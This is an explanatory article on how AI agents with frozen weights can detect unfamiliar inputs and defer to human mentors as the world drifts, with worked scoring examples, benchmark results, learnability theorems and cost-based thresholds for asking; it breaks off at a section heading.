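# Out-of-distribution detection and deferral by unchanging AI agents in an unfamiliar world

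## What it means for the world to become unfamiliar to a fixed model

In machine learning, out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs unlike the data a system learned from. A cautious system that recognises such an input defers, passing the decision to somebody else instead of acting on a guess. Much of the research on detection uses image classifiers, which their makers can retrain or replace when performance slips. An AI agent that goes decades or even centuries without retraining is a harder case, because the world keeps changing while the agent's training stays the same.

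### What stays fixed and what can still change

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that training algorithms adjust these weights when the model makes mistakes. Using the model after training, called inference, does not change them. Here, a fixed model is one whose weights never change after training.

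A model with fixed weights can still behave differently when its input changes. The model can be written as a function f_θ(x), where θ is the weights and x is everything that reaches the model at a given moment. Freezing θ fixes the function, but x can still be anything. *Memento-Skills* (2026), a paper on agents that build their own library of skills, concludes that with θ fixed, all adaptation has to come through the input. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) draw a similar boundary in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, after searching 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for definitions. They define the model as the trained parameters plus the architecture (the layout of the network), and the system as the model plus whatever surrounds it, such as the interface. An AI agent is a system in this sense, since it combines a model with software that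 lets it plan, keep notes, browse the web or operate a computer.

An agent that answers letters for a pension office has weights that date from the year of its training. Its prompt, which contains standing instructions and the current letter, changes with every letter. The office can add new regulations to the documents the agent searches, the agent can write notes for later use, and an engineer can change its tools.

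An early test of Gemini 3, a Google model with training data that ran only through 2024, showed how much this surrounding material matters. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* recounts that the model, without an internet connection, kept rejecting the date and accused the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy of trickery. It accepted the date once it had live information, although its weights had not changed.

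Notes can help a fixed model complete tasks it would otherwise fail, as well as correct a date. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) ran agents with frozen weights on a simulated bank help desk, where an agent has to find the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents. They gave the agent 97 tasks, four times each. With the open-weight model Mistral Large, a baseline agent that searched the documents but kept no notes failed 84 of the tasks on all four attempts. They then had the agent write a short rule after each attempt. When it learned only whether it had succeeded, its success rate rose to 1.6 times the baseline. When it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure, the rate rose to 2.6 times the baseline, and the agent solved 22 of the 84 tasks at least once.

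The three work for a company that sells memory systems, and the design suits such a system because each task came round again and the verdicts were always right. So the gain applies to situations that recur after somebody has supplied the truth about them. Notes help much less on a first encounter, when an agent most needs to recognise that it is out of its depth. Notes also decay. Tablan and colleagues cite work by Zahn and Chana in which memory kept in the prompt lost 60% of its facts to repeated condensing and dropped some constraints on the agent's behaviour without warning. Over a long enough run, the material around the weights may be less stable than the weights themselves.

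### Unfamiliar inputs and changed rules

The training distribution is the range of inputs a model trained on and how often each kind appeared. A year in which half the pension agent's letters came from people aged 104 would depart from this distribution, even if the agent had trained on a few such letters. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that comes from a different distribution than the training data, such as a claim under a treaty that two countries signed after training ended.

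The definition of "out-of-distribution" is loose. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, adds that the distribution has to suit the application, and observes that most work in the field uses the term more narrowly, for inputs that belong to a category absent from training. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) uses examples from driving to distinguish new categories from familiar categories under new conditions. A bicycle is a new category for a car whose software has no category for bicycles, while driving at night presents the usual categories under conditions that may degrade the car's performance. Most developers of large language models do not publish their training data, so outsiders can only estimate what is familiar to these models.

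Unfamiliar situations can be dangerous even though models often generalise well, because the training data may not determine what to do. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda by Plaut from the University of California, Berkeley, gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee on an uncluttered worktop and is then used on one with a vase. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and the training data are compatible with all three. The robot cannot learn which is true by getting better at making coffee, so it needs outside information.

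The vase is a new input. The world can also change so that the same input calls for a new response, and it pays to keep the two apart. Let X be the input and Y the right response:

- Input shift is a change in P(X), the mix of inputs that arrive, while the right response to each stays as it was. The pension office starts to get more letters from people who have retired abroad. The correct reply to any particular letter is what it always was.
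- Rule change is a change in P(Y | X), the right response given the input. The government raises the pension age from 65 to 67. A letter that reads "I am 66, may I claim?" is the same letter, word for word, and the correct answer has gone from yes to no.

The research literature calls these "virtual" and "real" drift, or covariate shift and concept drift, though usage varies. Both can happen at once. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) notes that real drift may or may not show up as a change in the inputs. This matters for an unchanging agent because a detector that sees only letters might detect the change involving pensioners abroad, but it can't detect the change in the pension age unless that change leads people to write different letters.

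Changes also differ in speed. A sudden drift happens between one time step and the next, as when the new pension age takes effect on 1 January. A gradual drift is small at each step but large in total, as when the vocabulary of the letters changes a little every year until a reader from the start of the series could barely follow them. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, call this kind "incremental" and use "gradual" for a transition in which old and new inputs arrive side by side in changing proportions. In this text, "gradual" always means drift in small steps.

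Hinder and colleagues also point out a problem with the simplest definition, under which drift has occurred when two inputs in a sample come from different distributions. Sampling the same source over the same period at two different rates can produce one sample with drift and one without. They therefore define drift as a property of the process that generates the data, and prove that there is no drift exactly when the data and the time of observation are statistically independent. For example, if the text of a letter gives any clue to its date, the stream of letters has drifted. Nearly any stream of human writing drifts by that standard, so the practical question is whether the drift is large enough to harm the agent's decisions.

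### Scores, thresholds and errors

To detect unfamiliar inputs, a program gives each one an unfamiliarity score, which is meant to be higher the less the input resembles the training data. An operator picks a threshold, and the program flags every input that scores above it. Suppose the pension office collects ten letters it knows to be familiar and ten it knows to be unfamiliar, and the program gives them the following invented scores.

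- Familiar: 4, 7, 9, 12, 15, 18, 22, 27, 41, 58
- Unfamiliar: 19, 33, 39, 46, 52, 61, 67, 74, 82, 90

Familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, so any threshold for separating them leads to some errors. The false-alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that the program flags, and the miss rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that it doesn't flag.

| Threshold | Familiar letters flagged | False-alarm rate | Unfamiliar letters missed | Miss rate |
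|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | none | 0% | 19, 33, 39, 46, 52 | 50% |
| 30 | 41, 58 | 20% | 19 | 10% |
| 18 | 22, 27, 41, 58 | 40% | none | 0% |

Researchers use the AUROC to compare scoring methods without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. In the example, the 10 unfamiliar and 10 familiar letters form 100 pairs. The unfamiliar letter with a score of 19 scores higher than six familiar ones. Those at 33 and 39 score higher than eight each, those at 46 and 52 score higher than nine each, and the remaining five score higher than all ten. The unfamiliar letter therefore has the higher score in 6 + 16 + 18 + 50 = 90 of the 100 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.90. A tie would count as half a pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

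AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs caught against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from high to low, and the area under it equals the pair count. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a standard benchmark, reports AUROC alongside the false-positive rate at one particular threshold, which is often less encouraging. In the example, the AUROC is 0.90, yet any threshold that catches every unfamiliar letter also flags four of the ten ordinary ones.

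Some papers score the other way round. In *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), a high score means the input is familiar, and the detector flags inputs below the threshold. An AUROC measures performance only on the unfamiliar inputs chosen for the test. The office above could test on the ten unfamiliar letters it had, but not on letters from the next century.

### The job in order

One could hope to avoid the problem instead. Plaut considers three ways. Training on every possible situation fails because the world keeps changing, so that an agent may meet something that was not even possible when it trained. Training the agent always to generalise correctly fails on cases like the vase. Constant human supervision fails on numbers and on speed, and a second AI system as supervisor can fail in the same way as the agent it supervises. His own proposal is that the agent should recognise unfamiliar or uncertain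 situations and then act cautiously or ask. For an agent with fixed weights and a long life, the work comes to this:

1. Score each input as it arrives.
2. Set a threshold, which means deciding how many false alarms to accept for each miss avoided.
3. Choose what follows a flag. The agent can abstain (decline to answer), defer (hand the decision to someone else) or ask (request guidance and then act on it). The person or system that it asks is its mentor. While it waits, it needs something harmless to do.
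4. Watch the stream of inputs over time, since a hundred letters can differ from last decade's hundred although no single letter looks odd.
5. Keep someone able to answer. Plaut concedes that asking breaks down beyond some ratio of agents to supervisors, and he holds that in high-stakes work people should not deploy agents they cannot at least partly supervise. Over centuries the office must also replace its mentors many times, with people who can still make sense of the agent's questions.
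6. Test the whole arrangement, and test it on a future that the model has not seen. Researchers can approximate this with vintage models, which they train only on text from before a set year.

The third step is more complicated for a fixed model. Plaut intends his agents to keep learning from their mentors, after deployment if necessary. A fixed model cannot store a mentor's answer in its weights, so the agent has to record it in notes, which are subject to the decay that Zahn and Chana found, or it will ask the same question again.

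### Why keep an agent unchanged, and why slow change may raise no alarm

Developers may freeze a model for a few years because retraining costs money and can damage what the model already does well. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main obstacle to retraining is the loss of certification. A released model gathers test reports, safety reviews and outside sign-offs that apply to one exact set of weights, so they no longer describe the model once its weights change.

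It doesn't take centuries for the world to become unfamiliar to a fixed model, but people might keep a model fixed for that long to preserve an agent's goals. The founders of a trust or the parties to a treaty, for example, might want an agent to pursue their purposes long after their deaths. A trained agent's goals depend largely on its weights, so each retraining could change them, by accident or because a later owner prefers different ones. Freezing the weights prevents such changes, which is why the idea matters to arguments about very long-lived institutions, such as those in the report *AGI and Lock-In*. But freezing the weights also rules out the usual way of correcting mistakes. If the founders specified the goal badly, the agent generalised it wrongly from its training examples, or the founders' successors reconsider it, nobody can correct the weights. Detection and deferral then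 have to do much of what retraining does elsewhere.

The central question is whether a fixed model can detect that its world has become unfamiliar, and gradual drift is the reason for doubt. Suppose the average unfamiliarity score of the pension letters rises by 0.2 points a year. That is negligible in any one year, since individual letters differ from one another by tens of points. After two hundred years the increase is 40 points, more than enough to push the average letter over a threshold of 30. An office that compares each year's letters with recent ones may never see a change worth reporting. An office that compares them with a stored sample from the start will eventually see it, but by then most letters may be flagged, with too few mentors to deal with them.

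Inputs become unfamiliar to a fixed model gradually, with no clear date when the change happens. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compare this to the puzzle of how many grains one can remove from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. They used a network trained on photographs in a thousand categories and sorted a much larger collection into eight levels by how far the content was from the training images. The lowest levels contained close relatives of the training categories, such as animal subspecies. For most of the detection methods they tested, AUROC was nearly 40% higher at the greatest distance than at the smallest, so the methods were weakest on inputs that differed only slightly from the training images.

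Their levels measure distance in pictures, not time, so applying the result to centuries of text is an inference. If it holds, a slowly drifting world spends many years in the range where detectors do worst, while the agent keeps answering letters. Long and colleagues recommend measuring how far an input has shifted instead of arguing over whether it is out of distribution. The pension office could do this from its first day by logging how far each year's letters are from the training data, even if none is flagged.

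## Scoring how unfamiliar a single input is, and how far the scores can be trusted

To log how far each letter lies from the training data, the pension office needs to score it with a single number. Most methods compute that number from a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories. Nearly all the evidence on these methods concerns pictures, though the arithmetic is the same for letters.

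### Five scores for five letters

A classifier first turns the input into a list of numbers called features. Each feature responds to some pattern that helped to tell the training categories apart. The classifier then weights and adds up the features to get one number per category, called a logit, and answers with the category that has the highest logit. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

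p_k = exp(ℓ_k) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j)

Suppose the pension office has a tiny classifier with two categories, pension claims and changes of address. Feature z₁ responds to words about claims and z₂ to words about moving house, and each category's logit is the matching feature. The office trained it on eight letters. The four claims have features (2, 2), (6, 2), (4, 1) and (4, 3), which average (4, 2). The four changes of address have features (0, 5), (4, 5), (2, 4) and (2, 6), which average (2, 5). In both groups the first feature has a variance of 2 and the second 0.5.

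Five new letters arrive. Two are familiar: an ordinary claim, and a muddled letter that mixes a claim with news of a move. Three are unfamiliar. A law firm files a bulk claim for 400 workers, full of pension vocabulary. A widow claims under a new treaty, in the ordinary words of a claim. The last letter is in an alphabet that the training data did not contain. The office can score them in five ways, each arranged so that a higher number means less familiar:

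- Maximum softmax probability: 1 − max_k p_k. The score is high when no category gets a high probability. For the ordinary claim, with logits 5 and 2, the top probability is e⁵ / (e⁵ + e²) = 0.95, so the score is 0.05.
- Energy: −ln Σ_k exp(ℓ_k). The score is high when all the logits are low. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it cannot separate a letter that strongly suggests both categories from one that suggests neither. Energy can.
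- Mahalanobis distance: min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c), where μ_c is the average of category c and Σ records how the features vary. It is a squared distance to the nearest category average that counts a departure for more in a feature that normally varies little. The bulk claim is 4 away from the average claim in the first feature and 1 in the second, which gives 4²/2 + 1²/0.5 = 10.
- Nearest-neighbour distance: min_i ‖z − z_i‖, the distance to the closest stored training input. Averaging over several neighbours makes it less sensitive to a single odd training letter.
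- Negative log-likelihood: −ln p(x), where p comes from a generative model, one that learns how probable whole inputs are. Real generative models work on pixels or words. To keep the example small, p here is a model of the two features, with half its weight on a bell curve around each category average.

| Letter | Features | Softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | Neg. log-likelihood |
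|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary claim (familiar) | (5, 2) | 0.05 | −5.05 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Muddled letter (familiar) | (3, 3) | 0.50 | −3.69 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| Bulk claim (unfamiliar) | (8, 1) | 0.001 | −8.00 | 10 | 2.2 | 7.5 |
| Treaty claim (unfamiliar) | (4, 2) | 0.12 | −4.13 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Unknown alphabet (unfamiliar) | (0, 0) | 0.50 | −0.69 | 16 | 2.8 | 10.5 |

The bulk claim scores as the most familiar of the five letters on softmax and energy, because its pension vocabulary drives one logit so high. The two distances and the likelihood flag it as unfamiliar. Softmax gives the muddled letter the same score as the one in an unknown alphabet. No score flags the treaty claim, because the network has no feature for treaties and the letter's features exactly match those of the average claim.

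A fixed model makes some of these scores easier to maintain. Softmax and energy need only the model's output. Mahalanobis distance also needs a small file of averages and variances, and nearest-neighbour distance needs the stored features of the training inputs. These files would have to be recomputed each time the model was retrained, but they stay valid while its weights are frozen.

### Distance and doubt as substitutes for unfamiliarity

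*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the failures in the table are general. A feature distance measures whether an input produces unusual features. Softmax and energy scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which label to assign. None of these scores measures whether the input came from a different distribution, and the paper argues that no adjustment to them will change that.

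Their simplest test of feature distance used a small network trained on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. They then gave it pictures of dogs. A network can separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks by features that dogs share, so its training did not require it to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The treaty claim fails for the same reason.

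Larger networks have the problem in a milder form. Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, and trained a linear classifier on the networks' features for both familiar and unfamiliar images. No real detector has this advantage, yet the classifier, which they call an oracle, still could not cleanly separate the two on the harder test sets. They call the remaining error irreducible, meaning that no detector using these features can remove it. That is slightly too strong, since the oracle could draw only flat boundaries and a more flexible classifier might do better.

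Useless features can also mask useful ones. Suppose a network has 512 independent features, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1 on familiar inputs. A familiar input's squared distance from the average is then about 512, give or take 32. An unfamiliar input that departs by four standard deviations in a single feature adds only 16 to that, so the AUROC is about 0.64. Scoring that feature alone would give an AUROC above 0.99.

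Li and colleagues measured how much this hurts detection in practice. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, on the familiar and unfamiliar features together, and kept whichever number of directions (32, 64, 128 or 256) worked best. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing the directions required the unfamiliar images, and an office has none of next century's letters to choose with. When they chose the directions that best exposed one set of unfamiliar images, detection of two other sets got worse. Two published methods that try to discount useless features using only the familiar data gave little or no improvement on vision transformers, the more accurate type of network in the test.

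A classifier's doubt about which label to give an input is an unreliable measure of unfamiliarity, because it can be high for familiar inputs and low for unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a classifier trained on ImageNet is rightly unsure how to label them. When Li and colleagues tested how well label doubt separated such photographs from images outside the thousand ImageNet categories, the AUROC was only around 0.6. They also trained a network only on cars and trucks, and it classified dogs as trucks as confidently as it did real trucks. Large ImageNet networks were often highly confident about close-up pictures of stripes.

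The team found something similar with text. They took BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it on pairs of sentences from image captions, which were not in its training data. At a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar pairs, every score they tried missed at least 95% of the caption pairs, which is no better than flagging pairs at random. These misses may do little harm, because the caption pairs pose the same task with the same three possible answers, so a model could fail to flag them and still label them correctly.

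### Why the scores work as well as they do

Scores based on logits do better than guessing on most tests. In the conference talk *AI in Open Worlds*, Dietterich (2024) offers the familiarity hypothesis, which he and Guyer published in 2022, as an explanation. According to this hypothesis, a network trained on other animals gives an elephant lower logits because the elephant activates fewer of the features the network learned, not because the network detects its trunk and tusks as new.

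To test this, they blurred the object in each photograph and measured how each feature changed. A feature that fell when the object was blurred had been responding to something present in the object. As the hypothesis predicts, most of the highest logit came from features that respond to something present and count in favour of a category. In a related experiment with six known and four new categories, training had pulled the known categories away from the centre of feature space. Most images from the new categories stayed near the centre, but some overlapped with known categories.

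That explains why standard distance methods can do badly, because an input near the centre is unfamiliar but does not lie far from everything else. Dietterich reports tests by Garrepalli with 80 known and 20 new categories of photograph. The highest logit gave an AUROC of 0.72, softmax probability gave 0.67, and two methods that look for outliers among the features gave 0.51 and 0.44. On other sets of categories he describes, the highest logit scored between 0.73 and 0.91.

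A detector of this kind ignores unfamiliar features added to a familiar object. Dietterich's example is an elephant with wings, which a network would still recognise as an elephant because all the elephant features are present. The detector also raises false alarms when something hides part of a familiar object. The pension agent would therefore miss an unprecedented clause in an otherwise ordinary claim, and may treat an ordinary claim as new because a page is missing. Missing the clause is the worse error, since new legal issues often appear as one new clause in a standard document.

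Dietterich concludes that detecting novelty needs distances or a model of how features occur together, and he hopes that training on very broad data will supply better features. A model trained on data covering most of the known world might have the features to represent a new kind of vehicle even if no such vehicle appeared in that data. An agent that must last centuries would still be using the features that were useful in the year it was trained.

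### Attempts to repair the scores

Li and colleagues tested several popular ways of improving detection, including training a larger network on more data, which helps. Even with features from the largest of their twelve models, which was pre-trained on images from across the internet, the oracle error was more than 5% on images close to the training categories. The best real detector did much worse than the oracle.

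Some of the improvement from scale may not carry over to future inputs. In a wider comparison of 54 models, those pre-trained on a larger collection were much better at detecting unfamiliar images, though their accuracy on familiar images hardly changed. The larger collection contained the supposedly unfamiliar images, so these models had already seen the test categories.

A second approach is outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to be unsure on a sample of unfamiliar images. Its training loss has two parts:

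loss = (error on familiar examples) + α × (distance from an even spread of probabilities on outliers)

Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the sets of new categories tested, though not on handwritten digits, which looked very different from the outliers used in training. It also lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on familiar categories under changed conditions, such as blurred or noisy pictures. This makes it a poor choice for a long-lived agent, because much of the change the agent will meet is ordinary tasks in altered form, and the training would make it less able to handle them without help.

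Adding an explicit "something else" category is similarly limited to kinds of novelty that somebody anticipated. The team trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines and gave it cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra category, since they resemble cups. It failed on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups or skyscrapers.

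Ensembles use several models and treat disagreement among them as a sign of unfamiliarity. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) explains that many different models fit the same training data plausibly and training picks only one, so that model's output far from the data is unreliable. Li and colleagues object that the disagreement shrinks as training data grow. With unlimited familiar data, the models would all agree, yet unfamiliar inputs would still exist. They tested a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks that kept a range of plausible values for its last layer instead of one. More training data narrowed the range, and detection got worse. The experiment shows that disagreement depends on how much familiar data the models have seen as well as on how strange the input is, but it varied only the last layer, so it doesn't show that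 full ensembles are useless at realistic amounts of data.

Adding a feature distance to a softmax score also gave mixed results. It helped some models on pictures of textures but gave no clear advantage on wild species or on categories close to the training ones.

### Modelling the data directly

A generative model learns how probable an input is instead of learning to separate categories, but it can still rate unfamiliar inputs as more probable than familiar ones. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reports this for a model called Glow, which was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then given photographs of house numbers. The paper measures improbability in bits per dimension, the average number of bits needed to encode one colour value of one pixel. New pictures from CIFAR-10 took 3.464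 bits and house numbers took 2.389. Each picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, so the average house number took about 3,300 fewer bits to encode, which means the model rated it more probable by a factor of about 2 to the power of 3,300.

The pattern recurred with other pairs of data sets and with two other types of generative model. It depended on direction, since a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher probability to animals and vehicles. In a simplified version of Glow, the team traced the effect to the average and variance of the pixel values together with the shape of the model's density. Variance can have this effect even in one dimension. If familiar values spread widely around zero and unfamiliar values are all close to zero, the unfamiliar ones fall where the density is highest.

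A more accurate model of the familiar data isn't necessarily better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model that fits the familiar data perfectly scores each value by its distance from 0, so it treats −2 and 2 as equally strange, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far to the left scores larger values as stranger. Because the unfamiliar values happen to be larger on average, its AUROC is about 0.92.

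Bayes' rule gives the general reason. For a fixed share of unfamiliar inputs, the odds that an input x is unfamiliar are proportional to

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

A generative model estimates only the denominator of this fraction. The numerator depends on what the unfamiliar data look like, and the training data contain no information about that.

One proposed fix is to check whether an input is typical instead of probable. In a standard bell curve with 100 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 10 units away, so a sample exactly at the centre would be suspicious. Li and colleagues reply that typicality depends on the property measured. For example, the central point is very unusual in its distance from the centre but normal in the average of its coordinates.

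Corrections to likelihood tend to fix one failure and cause another. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compares several on a model trained on grey pictures of clothes. Plain likelihood gave an AUROC of 0.165 on handwritten digits, so it ranked most digits as more familiar than the clothes. Correcting for each picture's complexity raised this to 0.932 but lowered the score on a collection of scenes from 1.000 to 0.508. A likelihood ratio raised the digit score to 0.864 but lowered the score on house numbers from 0.998 to 0.546. The paper's own method scored at least 0.887 on all eight test sets. For text, the quantity that corresponds to likelihood is surprisal, which language models already compute in ordinary use.

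### When detection is possible in principle

The failures so far concern particular methods, and a better method might exist. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask when any method could succeed. A learner sees examples of familiar inputs and none of unfamiliar ones. It must then classify new inputs, of which a share α are unfamiliar. In the simplest version its risk is its overall error rate:

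risk = (1 − α) × false-alarm rate + α × miss rate

Detection is learnable for a family of possible worlds if a single algorithm, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as desired to the lowest achievable risk in every world in the family. A world here is a pair of distributions, one familiar and one unfamiliar.

Their first impossibility result covers families in which familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. The best decision then depends on α, which cannot be learned from the training data. Suppose one type of letter makes up 20% of familiar letters and 60% of unfamiliar ones. If 10% of all letters are unfamiliar, familiar letters of this type make up 18% of all mail and unfamiliar ones 6%, so the office should accept the type. If half of all letters are unfamiliar, the shares are 10% and 30%, so the office should flag it. The training letters are identical in both cases, so no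 algorithm can choose correctly in both. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, credit Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) with an earlier discussion of overlap. They also observe that knowing α removes the obstacle for some families, although errors remain wherever the two kinds of input overlap.

Fang and colleagues also prove that detection can be impossible to learn even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. For detectors built from ordinary fully connected neural networks, they show that detection is learnable in that setting only when the set of possible inputs is finite. Garov and Chaudhuri extend the negative result to any detector, even if the number of examples needed can vary without limit from world to world. Any finite sample of familiar inputs is consistent with infinitely many worlds, which between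 them place unfamiliar inputs almost anywhere the sample doesn't cover. An algorithm that can't tell these worlds apart must either flag nearly every new input, including many familiar ones it hasn't seen, or accept inputs that are unfamiliar in some of the worlds. As a result, no algorithm can guarantee a risk below α(1 − α) in every world. If 10% of letters are unfamiliar (α = 0.1), that bound is 9%, while accepting every letter gives a risk of 10%.

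Their "no free lunch" theorem assumes that, for arbitrarily large sets of inputs, the family contains a world for every way of dividing the set into familiar and unfamiliar inputs and every way of spreading probability over each part. An example with 300 kinds of letter makes the proof easy to follow. Of these, 200 chosen at random are familiar and equally common, and the other 100 are unfamiliar.

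1. The office trains on 100 letters, so it sees at most 100 kinds, all familiar.
2. At least 200 kinds remain. Exactly 100 of these are unfamiliar and at least 100 are familiar, and nothing in the sample tells them apart.
3. If the detector flags every unseen kind, it flags at least half of all familiar letters, for a risk of at least (1 − α)/2.
4. If it accepts every unseen kind, it misses all the unfamiliar letters, for a risk of at least α.
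5. A mixture of the two does no better on average, because the same gamble applies to every unseen kind.

So for some division of the 300 kinds, the expected risk is at least the smaller of α and (1 − α)/2. A larger sample doesn't help, because the same construction works for N training letters and 3N kinds. If 10% of letters are unfamiliar, the guaranteed risk is no lower than the risk of accepting everything.

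The theorems also show which assumptions make detection possible. Suppose every unfamiliar input lies more than some known distance τ from all familiar ones. The office can then accept a letter only if it lies within τ of a training letter, which is nearest-neighbour distance with a threshold of τ. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar letter, and as the training sample grows it eventually accepts nearly all familiar ones. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that it works, and that the office can calculate in advance how many letters it needs if it also knows a limit on how widely the familiar ones are spread. They reach similar results without this gap between the two kinds of input if the density of either kind is known to change smoothly, because a smooth density cannot be concentrated right next to inputs of the other kind.

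Gradual drift undermines the first assumption, because new letters appear just beyond the familiar ones and leave no gap for τ to measure. The smoothness assumption might still hold, but the office would need to know how smooth the distribution of letters is, and the assumption would still require that familiar and unfamiliar letters not overlap. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a detection algorithm that works everywhere.

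### Benchmark figures and the case for imperfect detectors

Li and colleagues provide figures for 14 networks trained or tested on ImageNet-1k. They set the threshold to flag 5% of familiar images and measured the share of unfamiliar images that passed. This share, called FPR@95, is what the pension letter example called the miss rate at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The near images below resemble ordinary ImageNet photographs but come from categories outside the thousand, and the far images are close-ups of textures. The score is maximum softmax probability.

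| Network | Near images missed | Far images missed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (small, older design) | 83.2% | 71.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 66.2% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 69.6% | 55.1% |
| ViT-G/14 DINOv2 (pre-trained on internet-scale data) | 56.2% | 48.0% |

The miss rate averaged 66.5% across all the networks and three sets of unfamiliar images, and the miss rates for other logit scores also averaged more than 60%. Larger networks did better, and every network in the table did better on far images than on near ones. But the strongest network still missed almost half of the far images, which a person would pick out at a glance.

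Those who favour detection can reply that even a poor detector is useful. Suppose 1,000 letters arrive and 100 are unfamiliar, the agent gets every unfamiliar letter wrong unless it asks, and the mentor is always right. With the miss rate of the best network on near images, the detector catches 44 of the 100 unfamiliar letters and flags 45 of the 900 familiar ones. The mentor reads 89 letters, and the agent's errors fall from 100 to 56. Sending 89 letters to the mentor at random would prevent only about nine errors. The ResNet-18 detector would send 62 letters to the mentor and prevent 17 errors, a much smaller gain but still better than chance. Where the office should set its threshold depends on how much harm an error does and how much of the mentor's time a referral takes.

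Garov and Chaudhuri offer a theoretical version of the reply. The impossibility theorems assume that an adversary picks the worst possible world for each algorithm, but real data and benchmarks may have properties that make detection easier. They suggest studying average cases and letting the detector examine new inputs in batches, which could reveal the share of unfamiliar ones. They add that an input's origin may matter less than whether the classifier gets it wrong. This partly justifies using the softmax score. Calling the muddled letter unfamiliar was a mistake, but sending it to a mentor might still be sensible, since the network couldn't distinguish a claim from a change of address.

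Neither reply helps with errors that repeat. The benchmarks count misses across many kinds of image, as if each new input had an independent chance of being caught. A frozen network gives the same input the same score every time, so if one treaty claim passes as ordinary, similar claims will keep passing while the treaty is in force. A second detector that fails on different letters would catch some of them, and so would a mentor who reads a random sample of the letters the agent did not flag.

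## Choosing a threshold, and choosing between acting and asking

The pension office can work out its threshold from how much harm an error does, how much trouble a question causes, and how likely the agent is to be wrong.

### Asking when an error would cost more

Suppose a wrong reply costs the office 100 units, counting the correction and the harm to the pensioner, and a question costs 1 unit of the mentor's time. Let p be the chance that the agent's best answer to a letter is wrong, and assume for now that the mentor is always right. Acting costs 100 × p on average and asking costs 1, so the agent should ask when

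100 × p > 1, which means p > 0.01.

If an error costs L and asking costs c, the agent should ask when its probability of error p is greater than c / L. This is Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who analysed the trade-off between errors and refusals in recognition systems in 1970. Many papers, including *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020), set L to 1, so the agent should answer only when its confidence is at least 1 − c. At the office's prices, that threshold is 99%.

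Mentors also make mistakes. If the mentor is wrong on a fraction q of such letters, the expected loss from asking is 1 + 100q, and the threshold rises to q + 0.01. An agent whose mentor gets 3% of them wrong should therefore answer alone when its own chance of error is at most 4%.

The agent only needs to know whether p is above or below the threshold, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with an asking cost of 0.2, where an agent that is more than 80% sure should answer, whether it is 88% or 96% sure. A threshold of 1% is harder to apply because the agent has to tell a 0.5% chance of error from a 2% chance, and the office would have to check a few hundred similar letters to see that difference.

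*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only if the exact probabilities are known, which they never are in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that Fumera and colleagues found the rule did badly when the estimates were far off, and proposed a separate threshold for each category. The estimates can be furthest off for unfamiliar letters. In the earlier example, the classifier gave the law firm's bulk claim only a 0.1% chance of not being a pension claim, so under the rule the agent would process it as one. If the agent's real chance of mishandling the letter was 50%, processing it cost 50 units on average, compared with 1 for asking.

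### Coverage and selective risk

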